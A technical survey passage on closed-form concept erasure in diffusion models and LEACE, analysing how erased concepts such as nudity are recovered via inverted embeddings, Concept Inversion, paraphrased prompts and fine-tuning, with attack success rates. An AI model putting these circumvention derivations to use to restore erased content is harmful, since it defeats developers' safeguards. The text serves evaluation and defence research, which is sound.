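Accuracy on the other classes in Stable Diffusion 1.4 falls by 2.4 points, even though the constraint is meant to keep the outputs for preserved embeddings exactly the same. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to position codes and the mixing of words in the text encoder. In their simplified account, the layer receives e + q, where e is the content of the word and q is its position code. The constraint makes the edit's effect zero on e but not on q, and no practical list of preserved embeddings could include every position. Mixing also adds information from the surrounding words, which the constraint does not cover.

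Both effects cause the edited layer to receive unlisted embeddings. The paper uses these effects to explain imperfect preservation, but they apply equally to erasure.

The FLUX results support this explanation. In those experiments, the researchers edited the embedding layer, where a word still has one fixed vector, before the encoder adds position codes or mixes words together. Accuracy on other classes fell by only 0.6 points. After they erased "cassette player", accuracy on seven further ImageNet classes fell by 0.4 points on average, against 4.4 with UCE. The images still differed from those of the unedited model, with an average LPIPS of 0.058, about half of UCE's 0.118 (identical images would score zero). One possible cause is that the prompts contained other words that were not on the preservation list.

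When ErasePro edits the text encoder, the zero residual applies only to its objective. Chen and colleagues note in a footnote that the residual for a whole module is "inherently non-zero due to residual connections", which add a block's input to its output. If the target and anchor enter a block as x and y, and the edited projections make attention produce the same result a for both, the block outputs x + a and y + a. The difference x − y remains, and the next layer's edit has to correct for it again.

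The residual connections around the U-Net's cross-attention carry image features, not text, so keys and values there can still match the anchor's exactly. If the equations include all 77 positions of a listed prompt, this match would nearly guarantee the anchor's picture. The guarantee is incomplete because the empty prompt also passes through the edited text encoder, and ErasePro has no constraint that keeps the empty prompt's keys and values unchanged.

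The SPEED edit does include such a constraint, for both the empty prompt and the start marker. In a test that erased Van Gogh's style, the constraint lowered the FID between the original and edited models' images for everyday captions from 26.3 to 25.0. *SPEED* also lists a broader limitation, which is that linear projections may fail to capture nonlinear interactions between concepts in a large model.

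### The stated goal and the solved equation

Zhang and colleagues set out to keep the probability of an undesired image at or below δ for every target prompt, and ideally at zero. The problem that they then solve is

minimise ‖W′x − Wy‖² subject to W′P = WP

Like UCE's problem, this one covers only listed embeddings and the outputs of one matrix. Double projection can reduce the squared error to zero, but none of the theorems gives a value of δ that follows from zero error.

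The tests on artistic styles show how large δ can remain. Before the edit, a CLIP-based classifier matched 81.5% of the images for Picasso prompts to Picasso. After double projection, it still matched 26%, even though the single-target theorem guarantees an exact fit for the listed embedding unless that embedding lies in the preserved space. The prompts were ordinary, non-adversarial ones that named the artist.

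## RECE: computing the embedding that undoes an edit

An edit changes what the layer does with the target's listed embedding, but some other embedding may still produce the target's old output. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for that embedding. Its method, RECE, calculates the embedding, erases it as well, and repeats both steps.

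### The least-squares problem

Let c be the embedding of an erased concept, such as "nudity". Call the 32 key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4 Wᵢ before the edit and Wᵢ′ after it. RECE looks for an embedding c′ that makes the edited matrices produce what the original ones produced for c:

minimise Σ ‖Wᵢ′c′ − Wᵢc‖²

In UCE the unknown was a matrix, and here it is an embedding. Setting the derivative with respect to c′ to zero gives

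c′ = (Σ Wᵢ′ᵀWᵢ′)⁻¹ (Σ Wᵢ′ᵀWᵢ) c

Gong and colleagues tried this on a model from which UCE had erased nudity. The prompt "nudity" produced landscapes and other unrelated images. When they fed c′ into the U-Net in place of the text encoder's output, the edited model generated images of nude people again.

### Why the match can be exact

The 32 matrices together impose about 25,000 equations on an embedding with only 768 entries, so one would expect the best c′ to leave a sizeable error. There is often no error at all, because of the form of the edit. In UCE's formula the old matrix W is a factor on the left, so the edit amounts to multiplying W by another matrix:

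W′ = WM, where M = (Σ c\*cᵀ + Σ ppᵀ + λI)(Σ ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ + λI)⁻¹

W factors out because UCE computes each anchor's output, Wc\*, with the old weights. M depends only on the embeddings and λ, and the same embeddings enter every layer, so M is the same for all 32 matrices. The edited model is therefore the original model with one linear map placed between the text encoder and the U-Net.

If M has an inverse, the attacker can choose c′ = M⁻¹c. Then W′c′ = WMM⁻¹c = Wc, in every layer and for keys and values alike. RECE's formula returns this same embedding. With S = Σ WᵢᵀWᵢ, it becomes

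c′ = (MᵀSM)⁻¹MᵀSc = M⁻¹c

This step requires S to have an inverse, which it does unless all 32 original matrices send some direction to zero.

The same method works for whole prompts. If the attacker multiplies all 77 vectors of a prompt by M⁻¹, and does the same for the empty prompt, the edited U-Net computes the same keys and values as the original model would from the unmodified embeddings. Given the same starting noise, it therefore generates the same image. The edit amounts to a change of coordinates for the text embeddings, so the U-Net can still generate every image it could before.

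Exact edits factor the same way. For a single target x with anchor y, ErasePro's change to the U-Net gives M = I + (y − x)xᵀ/‖x‖². Double projection gives M = I + (y − x)rᵀ/‖r‖², where r is the part of x orthogonal to the preserved embeddings. ErasePro also edits the text encoder, but an attacker who supplies embeddings directly never runs the encoder.

### An example in two dimensions

Take a target x = (1, 0) and an anchor y = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. ErasePro's formula gives, row by row,

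M = [[0.6, 0], [0.8, 1]]

Multiplying M by x gives y, as an exact edit requires. The inverse is

M⁻¹ = [[1.667, 0], [−1.333, 1]]

and the embedding that undoes the edit is x′ = M⁻¹x = (1.667, −1.333). As a check, the first entry of Mx′ is 0.6 × 1.667 = 1, and the second is 0.8 × 1.667 − 1.333 = 0. The edited layer therefore gives Wx for x′, which is the target's old output.

In general, x′ = x − (y − x)‖x‖²/(x·y). The embedding x′ starts at the target x and moves directly away from the anchor y, far enough to cancel the shift the edit will apply. The less the target and anchor overlap, the further x′ must move.

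### When the edit has no inverse

The determinant of M in ErasePro's single-target edit is x·y/‖x‖². It is zero when the target and anchor are orthogonal, and M is then singular, meaning that it has no inverse. With x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1),

M = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

This matrix sends any embedding (a, b) to (0, a + b). The output never has a component along x, which proves that no embedding, listed or not, can restore the target's old output. But the matrix removes only one of 768 directions, and the concept's embedding in another sentence may lie mostly along the others.

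Developers are unlikely to get this protection by accident, because a good anchor resembles its target and their embeddings therefore overlap. A close anchor does less damage to the model but makes the edit easier to invert.

An exact edit also becomes singular if it maps two different embeddings to the same point, because it then maps their difference to zero. This happens when two targets share an anchor, or when a developer using double projection puts the anchor on the preservation list. In the second case, M removes the direction r, and the attacker can recover only the part of the target that lies in the preserved space, which is most of the target if it closely resembles the preserved concepts.

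UCE usually stays invertible even in these cases, because its basis terms preserve a little of the old output. If the target x and the anchor y are orthogonal and of length 1, and λ = 0.1, the embedding 11x − 10y restores the target's old output exactly. An attacker who can choose embeddings freely can amplify the small residual in this way, so the residual matters more against such an attacker than it does for the listed prompt.

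### Who can supply such an embedding

The derivation assumes an attacker who can choose any vector. An attacker who can only type text has to find words that the encoder turns into c′, and there may be none. The encoder has a finite set of outputs in a 768-dimensional space, and its final layer normalisation limits their length. An encoder that produced only vectors of length 1 could not produce the example's x′, which has length 2.13. It might still produce a vector in the same direction, which would restore Wx at 47% of its strength. The vectors at all 77 positions also have to come from the same text.

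Feeding vectors into an open-weight model is easy. The download page for RECE's edited models, *Model zoo of Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, provides the weights in the format used by diffusers, a standard software library that accepts prompt embeddings as input.

RECE's formula contains the original weights, and anyone who has those can run the original model, so the formula is mainly useful to developers as a test. M⁻¹ is more useful to an attacker, because computing it takes only the text encoder, the list of concepts and the value of λ. The download page gives RECE's settings for UCE as 0.1 for both preservation weights. If a company released only an edited model, an attacker who guessed the company's list of concepts could invert the edit without the original model.

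### The repair loop

RECE begins with a UCE edit. It then calculates c′ for each target, redirects c′ to the anchor with UCE's formula, and repeats both steps on the new weights. Gong and colleagues ran three rounds for nudity and one for artistic styles. The nudity edit took 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE alone.

Each round multiplies the weights by a further matrix. After T rounds the edited matrix is

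W′ = WM₀M₁…M_T

A product of invertible matrices is invertible, so the embedding M_T⁻¹…M₁⁻¹M₀⁻¹c restores the old output exactly. Each repair blocks the embedding that undid the previous edit but creates a new one. Unless one of the matrices is singular, some embedding will still restore the old output, however many rounds the developer runs.

Repairs can still make an attack harder. Suppose the developer repairs the two-dimensional example with a second exact edit that sends x′ to y. The embedding that now restores Wx is about (−71, 144), roughly 75 times as long as x′. The increase is this large because x′ is almost orthogonal to y, so typical repairs probably increase the length less. The repair also disturbs the first edit, changing the output for x from W(0.6, 0.8) to W(0.37, 1.27), because the second edit lists only the new embedding, as in RECE's algorithm.

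Repeated repairs damage the model, and Gong and colleagues add a penalty on the length of c′ to limit this:

minimise Σ ‖Wᵢ′c′ − Wᵢc‖² + λ‖c′‖²

The RECE paper proves that erasing an embedding of zero leaves the weights unchanged, and infers that erasing a short one does little harm. RECE therefore penalizes the embedding's length. But an embedding of zero does not bring back the target, so a strong penalty also weakens the repair. The paper sets the penalty's weight, λ, to 0.1 for nudity and 0.001 for styles. This λ is separate from UCE's.

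To decide when to stop, the researchers generated an image from the latest c′ before erasing it. The images contained nudity in the first three rounds but not in the next two, so they kept the model from the end of the third round. This is a sensible rule for limiting damage, but it does not prove that the concept has gone, because the unpenalised inverse still existed even though the penalised formula no longer produced an embedding that restored the concept.

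### How much the repairs helped

Gong and colleagues generated one image for each I2P prompt and used NudeNet to count exposed body parts. For the attacks, they used 143 I2P prompts that strongly evoke nudity. UnlearnDiff and P4D use the edited weights to search for text that makes the edited model generate nudity, while Ring-A-Bell constructs prompts without access to the model.

| Test | Original model | UCE | RECE |
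|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts detected on I2P | 646 | 186 | 66 |
| Same, without feet, bellies and armpits | 304 | 75 | 18 |
| UnlearnDiff success rate (%) | – | 79.6 | 65.5 |
| P4D success rate (%) | – | 80.3 | 64.8 |
| Ring-A-Bell success rate (%) | 83.1 | 33.1 | 13.4 |

On ordinary prompts, and against the attacker without access to the weights, the repairs removed more than half of what UCE had left behind. They did much less against attackers with the weights, who still succeeded about two-thirds of the time. Those attackers had to work through text, but any prompt that brought back enough of the concept counted as a success, so they did not need the exact inverse embedding.

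The nudity that remained after RECE's edits also depended on what the word "nudity" had represented in the original model. In 60 images that the original model generated for that word, the detector found 89 female body parts and one male. RECE derives every new embedding from that same word. On I2P, it reduced female detections from 204 to 8, but male ones only from 56 to 10.

Repairs to object erasure did little harm to other classes in most cases. A single round cut the share of recognisable churches from 8.4% to 2.0% without harming other classes. For garbage trucks, the share fell from 14.8% to zero, but accuracy on the other nine classes dropped from 78.7% to 65.4%.

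A later comparison found no such drawback. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased two flowers and two dog breeds, one at a time. Camellias remained recognisable in 32% of images after UCE and in none after RECE. RECE also preserved the related flowers and breeds better in all four cases. There is no obvious reason why an extra round of erasure would help neighbouring concepts, so the two methods may have run with different preservation settings.

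### CURE: erasing a subspace

RECE adds embeddings to the list one at a time. *CURE* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) instead removes a whole subspace, the set of directions that a group of embeddings spans. It uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the target prompt's embeddings, then shrinks an embedding's component along those directions, without using an anchor. If the developer names concepts to retain, a further term restores the directions that those concepts share with the target.

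A setting called α determines how much of each direction survives. If a direction accounts for a share r of the target embeddings' squared length, the edit leaves this fraction of it:

(1 − r) / ((α − 1)r + 1)

Das Biswas and colleagues used α = 5 for nudity. At that setting, a direction with half the total keeps about 17% of its strength, and a direction with a tenth of the total keeps 64%.

The operation multiplies every key and value matrix on the right by the same matrix P, so W′ = WP. This is the same factorisation as before, with P in place of M. Unless the target has only one direction, the fraction is above zero for every finite α, so P is invertible and an attacker who can supply embeddings can restore the old outputs with P⁻¹c. In the nudity example, this means multiplying the half-share direction by six.

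Only an infinite α removes the subspace completely, but it also makes the model worse at generating other concepts. When Das Biswas and colleagues erased "cat" with α = 2, a classifier still recognised cats in 8% of images and other animals in 94%. With α infinite, those rates fell to 0% and 52%.

Their nudity results were nevertheless much better than RECE's, with 11 detected body parts on I2P and a 1.3% success rate for Ring-A-Bell. They add that highly adversarial prompts may still cause partial leakage. A later retest, shown in the table further down, found far more leakage.

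### SPACE: editing each entry separately

Novello and Tonello's method, SPACE, keeps UCE's objective and adds a penalty on the absolute value of every matrix entry. In Stable Diffusion XL, it sets 80% to 90% of the entries in the key and value matrices to zero. The penalized objective has no closed-form solution, so the software repeats a simple update up to 1,000 times, which takes less than two minutes.

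SPACE sets individual entries to zero, in different places in each matrix, so the result is no longer W times a shared M. In general, no embedding then restores the old outputs in all layers at once, though RECE's formula would still give the one that comes closest. Novello and Tonello ran collections of attack prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but did not test that embedding. The strongest setting of SPACE produced nudity for 6.3% of MMA's adversarial prompts, against 20.9% for RECE and 61.9% for UCE. On Ring-A-Bell, RECE did better, with 17.9% against 24.5% for SPACE.

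The wider effect is not very selective. After an attempt to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion XL, a classifier still recognised it in 72% of images, while recognition of Picasso's style, which was not targeted, fell from 100% to 58%.

### PURE: editing from activations

UCE, RECE and CURE start from the text encoder's output for a few short prompts, while PURE starts from activations inside the U-Net during image generation. Moon, Jun and colleagues presented PURE in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) and renamed it CASE in a revised paper, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (2026).

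They first tested how well each starting point represents a concept. They used six short prompts, such as "a photo of Pikachu", to find the main directions in the text embeddings and, separately, in the activations (the outputs of the cross-attention layers). They trained a simple classifier on each and tested it on longer, more natural prompts for the same concept. The text classifier recognised 12% of these prompts and the activation classifier 64%. Every test prompt expressed the concept, so the test does not measure false alarms.

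PURE generates images for each prompt from ten random starts, in ten steps each, and records the activations in every layer. In each layer, it finds the directions that account for 95% of the recorded activations and removes them from the keys and values. For prompts that should keep working, the edit leaves the corresponding directions unchanged. The formula is W′ = EW, so E acts on the layer's output and not on the prompt embedding. E is different for each layer, so one embedding generally can't undo all 16 changes at once.

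For nudity, PURE uses no retained prompts, and E removes its chosen directions completely, so no embedding can produce a key or value with a component along them. This is a layer claim that covers every input, and none of the usual text-side edits provides one. However, the directions are estimated from 50 prompts, and nothing proves that they capture every way the U-Net can draw nudity. The guarantee does not even extend to the layer's averaged output, because Stable Diffusion splits each value into parts and averages each part with separate weights.

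Moon and colleagues also retested UCE and CURE. The table gives success rates for nudity in per cent.

| Attack | UCE | CURE, in its own paper | CURE, retested | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 42.7 | 1.3 | 59.2 | 2.7 |
| MMA | 94.0 | 16.9 | 98.0 | 4.0 |
| UnlearnDiff | 99.2 | 28.1 | 98.3 | 34.7 |

The two evaluations of CURE used slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion and different prompts. Those differences hardly explain the gap between 1.3% and 59.2%, and until somebody explains it, neither set of figures is a safe basis for judging CURE. The gap is also a reason to wait for an independent test of PURE.

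PURE's protection against nudity reduced the score for preserving nearby concepts from 60.9% to 40.2%, while UCE kept it at 57.1%. When erasing a celebrity, PURE preserved other celebrities better than UCE (60.7% against 47.4%) but left the erased person recognisable in 10.2% of images, against 0.2% for UCE.

Adding more prompts did not fix the text-based approach. When Moon and colleagues increased the target prompts for their text-based Pikachu edit from 6 to 50, Pikachu appeared less often, but other characters were rendered less well. When they retained more characters, Pikachu appeared more often again. The activation-based version was more consistent at both suppressing Pikachu and preserving other characters. They caution that their figures measure relative suppression and do not certify complete removal. An attack that optimised an embedding directly instead of using text still recovered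 nudity from PURE 23.2% of the time.

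## Concept Inversion: searching the edited model for the erased concept

The algebra behind RECE proves that some embedding can undo an edit, but the text encoder may never produce that embedding. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) searched for encoder inputs that bring the target back, a method they called Concept Inversion. They tested it on seven erasure methods from the first nine months of 2023: UCE, four methods that fine-tune the model, and two that leave the weights alone and steer each image away from the target during generation. All seven suppressed the target when the prompt named it, but Concept Inversion brought the target back in every case.

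### What the search looks for

The attacker in this threat model can read the edited weights, knows which erasure method the developer used, and has moderate computing power and some pictures of the target, which an image search can supply. Pham and colleagues don't allow the attacker to change the weights, because the attacker could then retrain the model on pictures of the target.

The text encoder first looks up a vector for each token in a fixed table. Concept Inversion searches for one new entry in that table, a vector for a made-up word, that makes the edited model's noise estimates most accurate on the example pictures. The idea comes from Textual Inversion, which lets users capture an object of their own in a new word without retraining the model. To test the vector, the researchers put the made-up word where the object's name would go in "A photo of a …".

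This vector can't be typed as text, because it need not match any real word. But it enters the model before the encoder runs, so the encoder still mixes it with the rest of the prompt and limits what reaches the U-Net. The attacker therefore has less freedom than one who feeds embeddings straight into the U-Net, but more than one who can only type prompts.

### Whether the search could invent the concept

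The search can choose any vector and has pictures to copy from, so it might be able to produce anything, including objects the model never learned. If so, its success would not show whether the concept had been erased. Pham and colleagues ran two control tests on Textual Inversion to check this.

One test searched the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 for four film characters. The researchers used the public image collection LAION-5B as a guide to the model's training data. It contains many copies of pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, but few or none of Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099. The other test used two small diffusion models trained from scratch on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one without zeros. In both tests, the search worked much worse for what the model had not seen.

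These controls are reported only as sample pictures, without success rates, and "much worse" could still mean partial success. Still, it seems unlikely that a single vector of 768 numbers could hold everything needed to draw a French horn in hundreds of different images, so most of that knowledge has to come from the weights.

### What the search found

Pham and colleagues generated 500 images for each of the ten ImageNet objects in UCE's original test. The table shows the percentage of each object's images that a ResNet-50 classifier assigned to the right class.

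| Object | Unedited model, ordinary name | After UCE, ordinary name | After UCE, learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 6.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Chain saw | 68.6 | 0.0 | 43.6 |
| Church | 79.6 | 10.0 | 82.2 |
| English springer | 93.6 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| French horn | 99.3 | 0.4 | 99.4 |
| Garbage truck | 83.2 | 16.4 | 89.6 |
| Gas pump | 76.6 | 0.0 | 73.0 |
| Golf ball | 96.2 | 0.2 | 18.6 |
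| Parachute | 96.2 | 1.6 | 94.2 |
| Tench | 79.6 | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Average | 77.9 | 2.9 | 59.4 |

After the edit, the words "French horn" produced a recognisable French horn in 2 of 500 images, while the learned embedding produced one in 497 of 500. Both tests used the same weights, so whatever UCE's equations guaranteed about the listed embedding still held when the model generated French horns from the learned one.

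The low scores are harder to interpret. The classifier seldom recognised cassette players even in images from the unedited model, so their low score is weak evidence of whether the edit erased them. Golf balls and tench came back in only about a fifth of images, but this does not prove that the model can no longer generate them, because the search may have settled on a poor vector.

The fine-tuning methods did not do clearly better. Ablating Concepts had the lowest average for ordinary names, 0.04%, but the search raised it to 45.5%. The search raised ESD's average from 0.2% to 60.1%. It failed completely for churches and English springers after Forget-Me-Not, another fine-tuning method. Pham and colleagues note that models on which the search works poorly can also produce poor images for unrelated prompts.

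A later study, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025), had co-authors from both the UCE and Concept Inversion teams. Across ten objects and three art styles, learned embeddings raised average recognition of the erased concepts from 4.4% to 71.2% after UCE, and from 4.0% to 58.2% after RECE. RECE's repairs, which target embeddings of this general kind, therefore removed only a small part of the weakness.

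### Erasure as input filtering

Pham and colleagues propose that the erasure methods act as input filters, so that the edited model treats certain inputs differently but can still draw the target from others. This is almost literally true of UCE, whose edited model is the original with one linear map placed in front of the U-Net. For the fine-tuning methods it is a hypothesis, and the researchers leave open why such different algorithms would share the same fault.

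As further evidence, they used embeddings learned on edited models in the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, which also drew the erased concept. They conclude that erasure merely remaps the concept to new embeddings.

"Remapping" may be the wrong word for this result. If the edit had moved the concept to a new place, the original model should not produce it from there. Transfer to the original model fits better with the idea that this model already responded to many descriptions of the concept, and that the edit blocked only some of them. The published demonstration also covers only one art style.

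Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested the hypothesis without searching for an input. They ran the first five of 50 generation steps with the unedited model and the rest with the edited one. When the edit was UCE, the classifier recognised the target in 42.7% of the finished images, and in 62.1% when the unedited model ran the first ten steps. It recognised the target in 78.0% of images made by the unedited model alone.

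The same test on another method suggests that an unfinished picture does not by itself make the object recognisable in the finished image. After gradient ascent, which fine-tunes the model to make images of the target less likely, the target was recognisable in only 1.1% and 3.2% of the images. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues class gradient ascent as destruction-based removal and UCE as guidance-based avoidance, which steers the model away from a concept it can still draw. Gradient ascent also did more harm to unrelated concepts, whose recognition rate was 52.2%, compared with 75.0% after UCE.

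### People who can only type

A learned embedding is a threat mainly for open-weight models, because users of a website that accepts only text cannot enter one. Determining whether typed prompts can also recover the erased concept requires tests with real text.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues used UnlearnDiff, an attack that searches for text directly, to bring back the target in 26.8% of images after UCE and 7.2% after RECE. These rates are far below those for learned embeddings (71.2% and 58.2%), so restricting attackers to real text protects the model to some extent.

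Newer results for RECE are less reassuring. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of erasing "church" from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Against RECE, P4D succeeded 62% of the time, UnlearnDiff 54% and Ring-A-Bell 42%. Against their own method, which fine-tunes the U-Net to remove a whole cluster of related descriptions instead of one word, the rates were 28%, 6% and 8%. They did not include UCE in the church test.

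The same attack on the same method gave 7.2% in one study and 54% in the other. The two numbers measure different things, because Lu, Kriplani and colleagues averaged image classifications over 13 concepts, while Li and colleagues reported attack success for churches alone. Neither is a safe estimate of the risk for a new concept.

Anyone can use a prompt that someone with the weights has found through P4D or UnlearnDiff. For a service that keeps its weights private, Ring-A-Bell's 42% is the most relevant of these figures, because that attack doesn't need access to the weights. An attacker can also try many prompts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

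Even an erased concept's ordinary name can bring it back if the user controls the generation settings. When Lu, Kriplani and colleagues added extra noise during generation, recognition after UCE rose from 4.4% to 21.9%. Part of this increase probably comes from their scoring, because they ran each test several times and kept the image that best matched the target.

### Prompts that never name the object

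Ordinary descriptions can also get around an edit, without any search. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, had ChatGPT write 50 prompts for each of ten common objects, many of which did not name the object. One prompt for "airplane" describes a black stealth bomber over a desert. After UCE, a detector found the erased object in 17.1% of images for simple prompts and 42.4% for the paraphrases, compared with 96.1% and 87.9% without the edit.

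The difference depended heavily on the object, so one overall success rate for paraphrases would hide the variation. The success rate rose from 8.7% with the simple prompt to 63.3% with paraphrases for birds, and from 11.3% to 49.3% for dogs, but stayed at about 16% for cats.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) tested 79 everyday objects with prompts that add a size, a colour or a material, such as "small red car". After UCE erased an object, these prompts still produced it about 30% of the time, down from about 93% before the edit. In one example, every edited model in the comparison had stopped drawing "a bird" but still drew a red bird.

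Erasing a general category had almost no effect on its members for vehicles and animals, but a larger effect for kitchen items. After UCE erased "vehicle", a classifier still labelled 94.2% of images from prompts for particular vehicles as vehicles, compared with 95.7% for the unedited model. For animals, the rate was slightly higher after the edit than before. For kitchen items, it fell from 94.5% to 63.1%.

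Listing more concepts to erase did not reliably solve this problem, so a developer who wants UCE to remove all vehicles may not succeed by adding cars, buses and bicycles to the list. When Saha and colleagues erased all 63 attribute variants of "couch" at once, the edited models still drew couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked better, which seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' finding that repeated UCE edits damage a model more than a joint edit does. The two results are compatible if part of the improvement came from general damage, because Saha and colleagues compared the two approaches only on whether the target still appeared.

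Close synonyms are an easier test. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) erases an object with its own method and then replaces the object's name with three synonyms, for example "jet", "aircraft" and "plane" for "airplane". It reports low recognition rates and concludes that simple rephrasing does not get around the method. But protection against synonyms is weak evidence of protection against prompts that describe a whole scene, as Huang and colleagues' prompts often did.

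### Revival by fine-tuning

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, let the attacker change the weights, which Pham and colleagues had not allowed. They used UCE to erase the ten ImageNet objects, then briefly fine-tuned each model to bring the object back. Average recognition rose from 11.2% to 58.3% with DreamBooth, a technique that ties a rare word to a few reference pictures, and to 48.8% with a procedure that reverses the training objective of ESD. (The paper's text gives 59.03% for the second procedure, but the ten results in its table average 48.8%.) In the timed runs, both took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card.

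Liu and Zhang conclude that the edit suppressed the objects without removing them. Their experiment supports this less firmly than Concept Inversion does, because fine-tuning on pictures can also teach a model something new. DreamBooth raised recognition of chain saws to 98.5%, well above the unedited model's 77.3%, so some of the gain may have been new learning. A comparison with a model that had never seen the objects would help separate new learning from recovered knowledge, but the study does not include one.

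This threat differs from a clever prompt because the attacker ends up with a different model, which no proof about the edited one covers. An operator who keeps the weights on its own servers can prevent such changes by not letting users fine-tune, but a developer who publishes the weights can't.

Fine-tuning can also revive a concept by accident. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased automobiles, ships and birds together, then fine-tuned the models on pictures of other objects. Recognition of the erased objects rose from 19.2% to 99.0% after ESD, but only from 2.3% to 3.0% after UCE. A developer who expects well-meaning users to adapt a model therefore has a reason to prefer UCE, even though deliberate retraining defeats it. However, in at least one of the object tests, fine-tuning led the UCE-edited model to draw an erased object when the prompt asked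 for something else.

### The case for blocking explicit requests

Pham and colleagues write that post hoc erasure gives a "false sense of security". They direct this at strong claims, such as the ESD developers' claim that their method permanently removes a concept from the weights. They also concede that all seven methods work when the prompt names the target, even for kinds of concept that the methods' developers had not tested. They accept that this gives real protection against openly offensive requests.

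Making the obvious prompt fail has practical value, because many people who misuse an image model will try it and then give up. For the ten objects, UCE reduced the success rate of such prompts from 77.9% to 2.9%, and the edit took less than a minute of computing. Concept Inversion requires the weights, example pictures and some technical skill, so it does not show that casual users will recover the target.

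The paraphrase results limit this defence further. Describing a bird without naming it takes no technical skill, and after UCE such descriptions still produced birds in 63.3% of images.

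## Closed-form edits in language models: LEACE and fact deletion

Researchers also apply closed-form edits to language models. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that removes information about a label, such as a person's gender, from a model's internal vectors. Its theorem covers a whole distribution of texts, including unlisted ones, but guarantees only that linear classifiers cannot recover the label. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit instead rewrite individual facts, and their equations cover only a list of inputs, as UCE's do.

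### The condition behind LEACE

Suppose BERT, a small language model, turns each short biography in a dataset into a vector x. The label z is 1 if the biography describes a woman and 0 if it describes a man. A linear classifier predicts z from a weighted sum of the entries of x, wᵀx + b. A constant guess ignores x and gives every biography the same probability, ideally the share of women in the data. Belrose and colleagues call x linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear classifier has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.

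They prove that x is linearly guarded exactly when every entry of x has zero covariance with z. The reason is easiest to see for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. Start from the best constant guess, p = E[z], with w = 0. The derivative of the average loss with respect to w is then

E[(p − z)x] = −Cov(x, z)

If the covariance is not zero, a small step in its direction gives the classifier a lower loss than the constant guess. If it is zero, the derivative at the constant guess is also zero, and because the loss is convex, the constant guess minimizes it.

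For other convex losses, the proof uses the mean vectors of the two groups, μ₁ and μ₀. The covariance equals p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), so it is zero exactly when the means are equal. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every vector with its group's mean cannot raise a linear classifier's average loss. If the two means are equal, this replacement gives the classifier the same vector for every biography, so it can only make a constant guess.

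An edit that multiplies x by a matrix P changes the covariance s = Cov(x, z) to Ps, so P has to map s to zero. Of all such edits, LEACE uses the one with the smallest average squared change. For a yes/no label, this is

r(x) = x − s · sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

where μ is the mean of x and Σ is its covariance matrix. The edit removes one direction. A developer can apply it to the vectors while the model runs, or merge it into the next weight matrix that reads them.

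### A label that survives the edit

In an example with four equally common texts, the two with label 1 have the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the two with label 0 have (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so s = (0.5, 0). The two entries are uncorrelated, so the formula sets the first to zero and leaves the second unchanged. The edited vectors are (0, 2) and (0, −2) for label 1, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) for label 0.

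Both groups now have a mean of zero, so logistic regression can do no better than a 50% guess. But a classifier that squares the second entry gets 4 for label 1 and 1 for label 0, so it is always right.

A neural network can do this kind of calculation itself. A layer with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can compute the absolute value of the second entry, and the next layer can then recover the label linearly. Belrose and colleagues therefore edit every layer in turn, fitting each edit to the vectors that the already edited layers produce. When they removed parts of speech from LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. The loss stayed at 0.69 when they removed random directions instead. The model clearly relies on this information, but they did not test whether a nonlinear classifier could still recover it.

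Even for linear classifiers, the theorem limits average loss but not accuracy. In the example, the linear rule "label 1 if the second entry is above 1.5" is right for three of the four texts. Training with a convex loss would not favour this rule over a constant guess, but an attacker could look for it directly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks one group above the other. A linear score can rank the groups better than chance even when their means are equal.

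### When the data change

The guarantee holds for the distribution used to compute s and Σ. It still holds if the share of texts with each label changes, because the group means stay equal. It can fail if the mix of texts within a label changes. Suppose that in new data, three quarters of the label-1 texts have the vector (1, 2). After the edit, the label-1 mean is (0, 1) and the label-0 mean is still (0, 0), so a linear classifier can again use the vectors to predict the label. In general, the edit turns a difference d between the group means into Pd, which is zero only if d points along s.

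LEACE's guarantee may also fail to hold on a subset of the original data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this global guarantee from one that holds within each group of a task, such as each profession. For example, women's edited vectors might lie one unit above men's among nurses and one unit below among surgeons. If all four groups are the same size, women and men have the same overall mean, but a linear classifier applied only to nurses can still recover gender.

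This may explain a result that Belrose and colleagues report for BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict professions from biographies and measured how differently it performed for men and women in the same profession. Erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, even though logistic regression could not recover gender from those vectors across the whole dataset.

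### Protection against nonlinear classifiers

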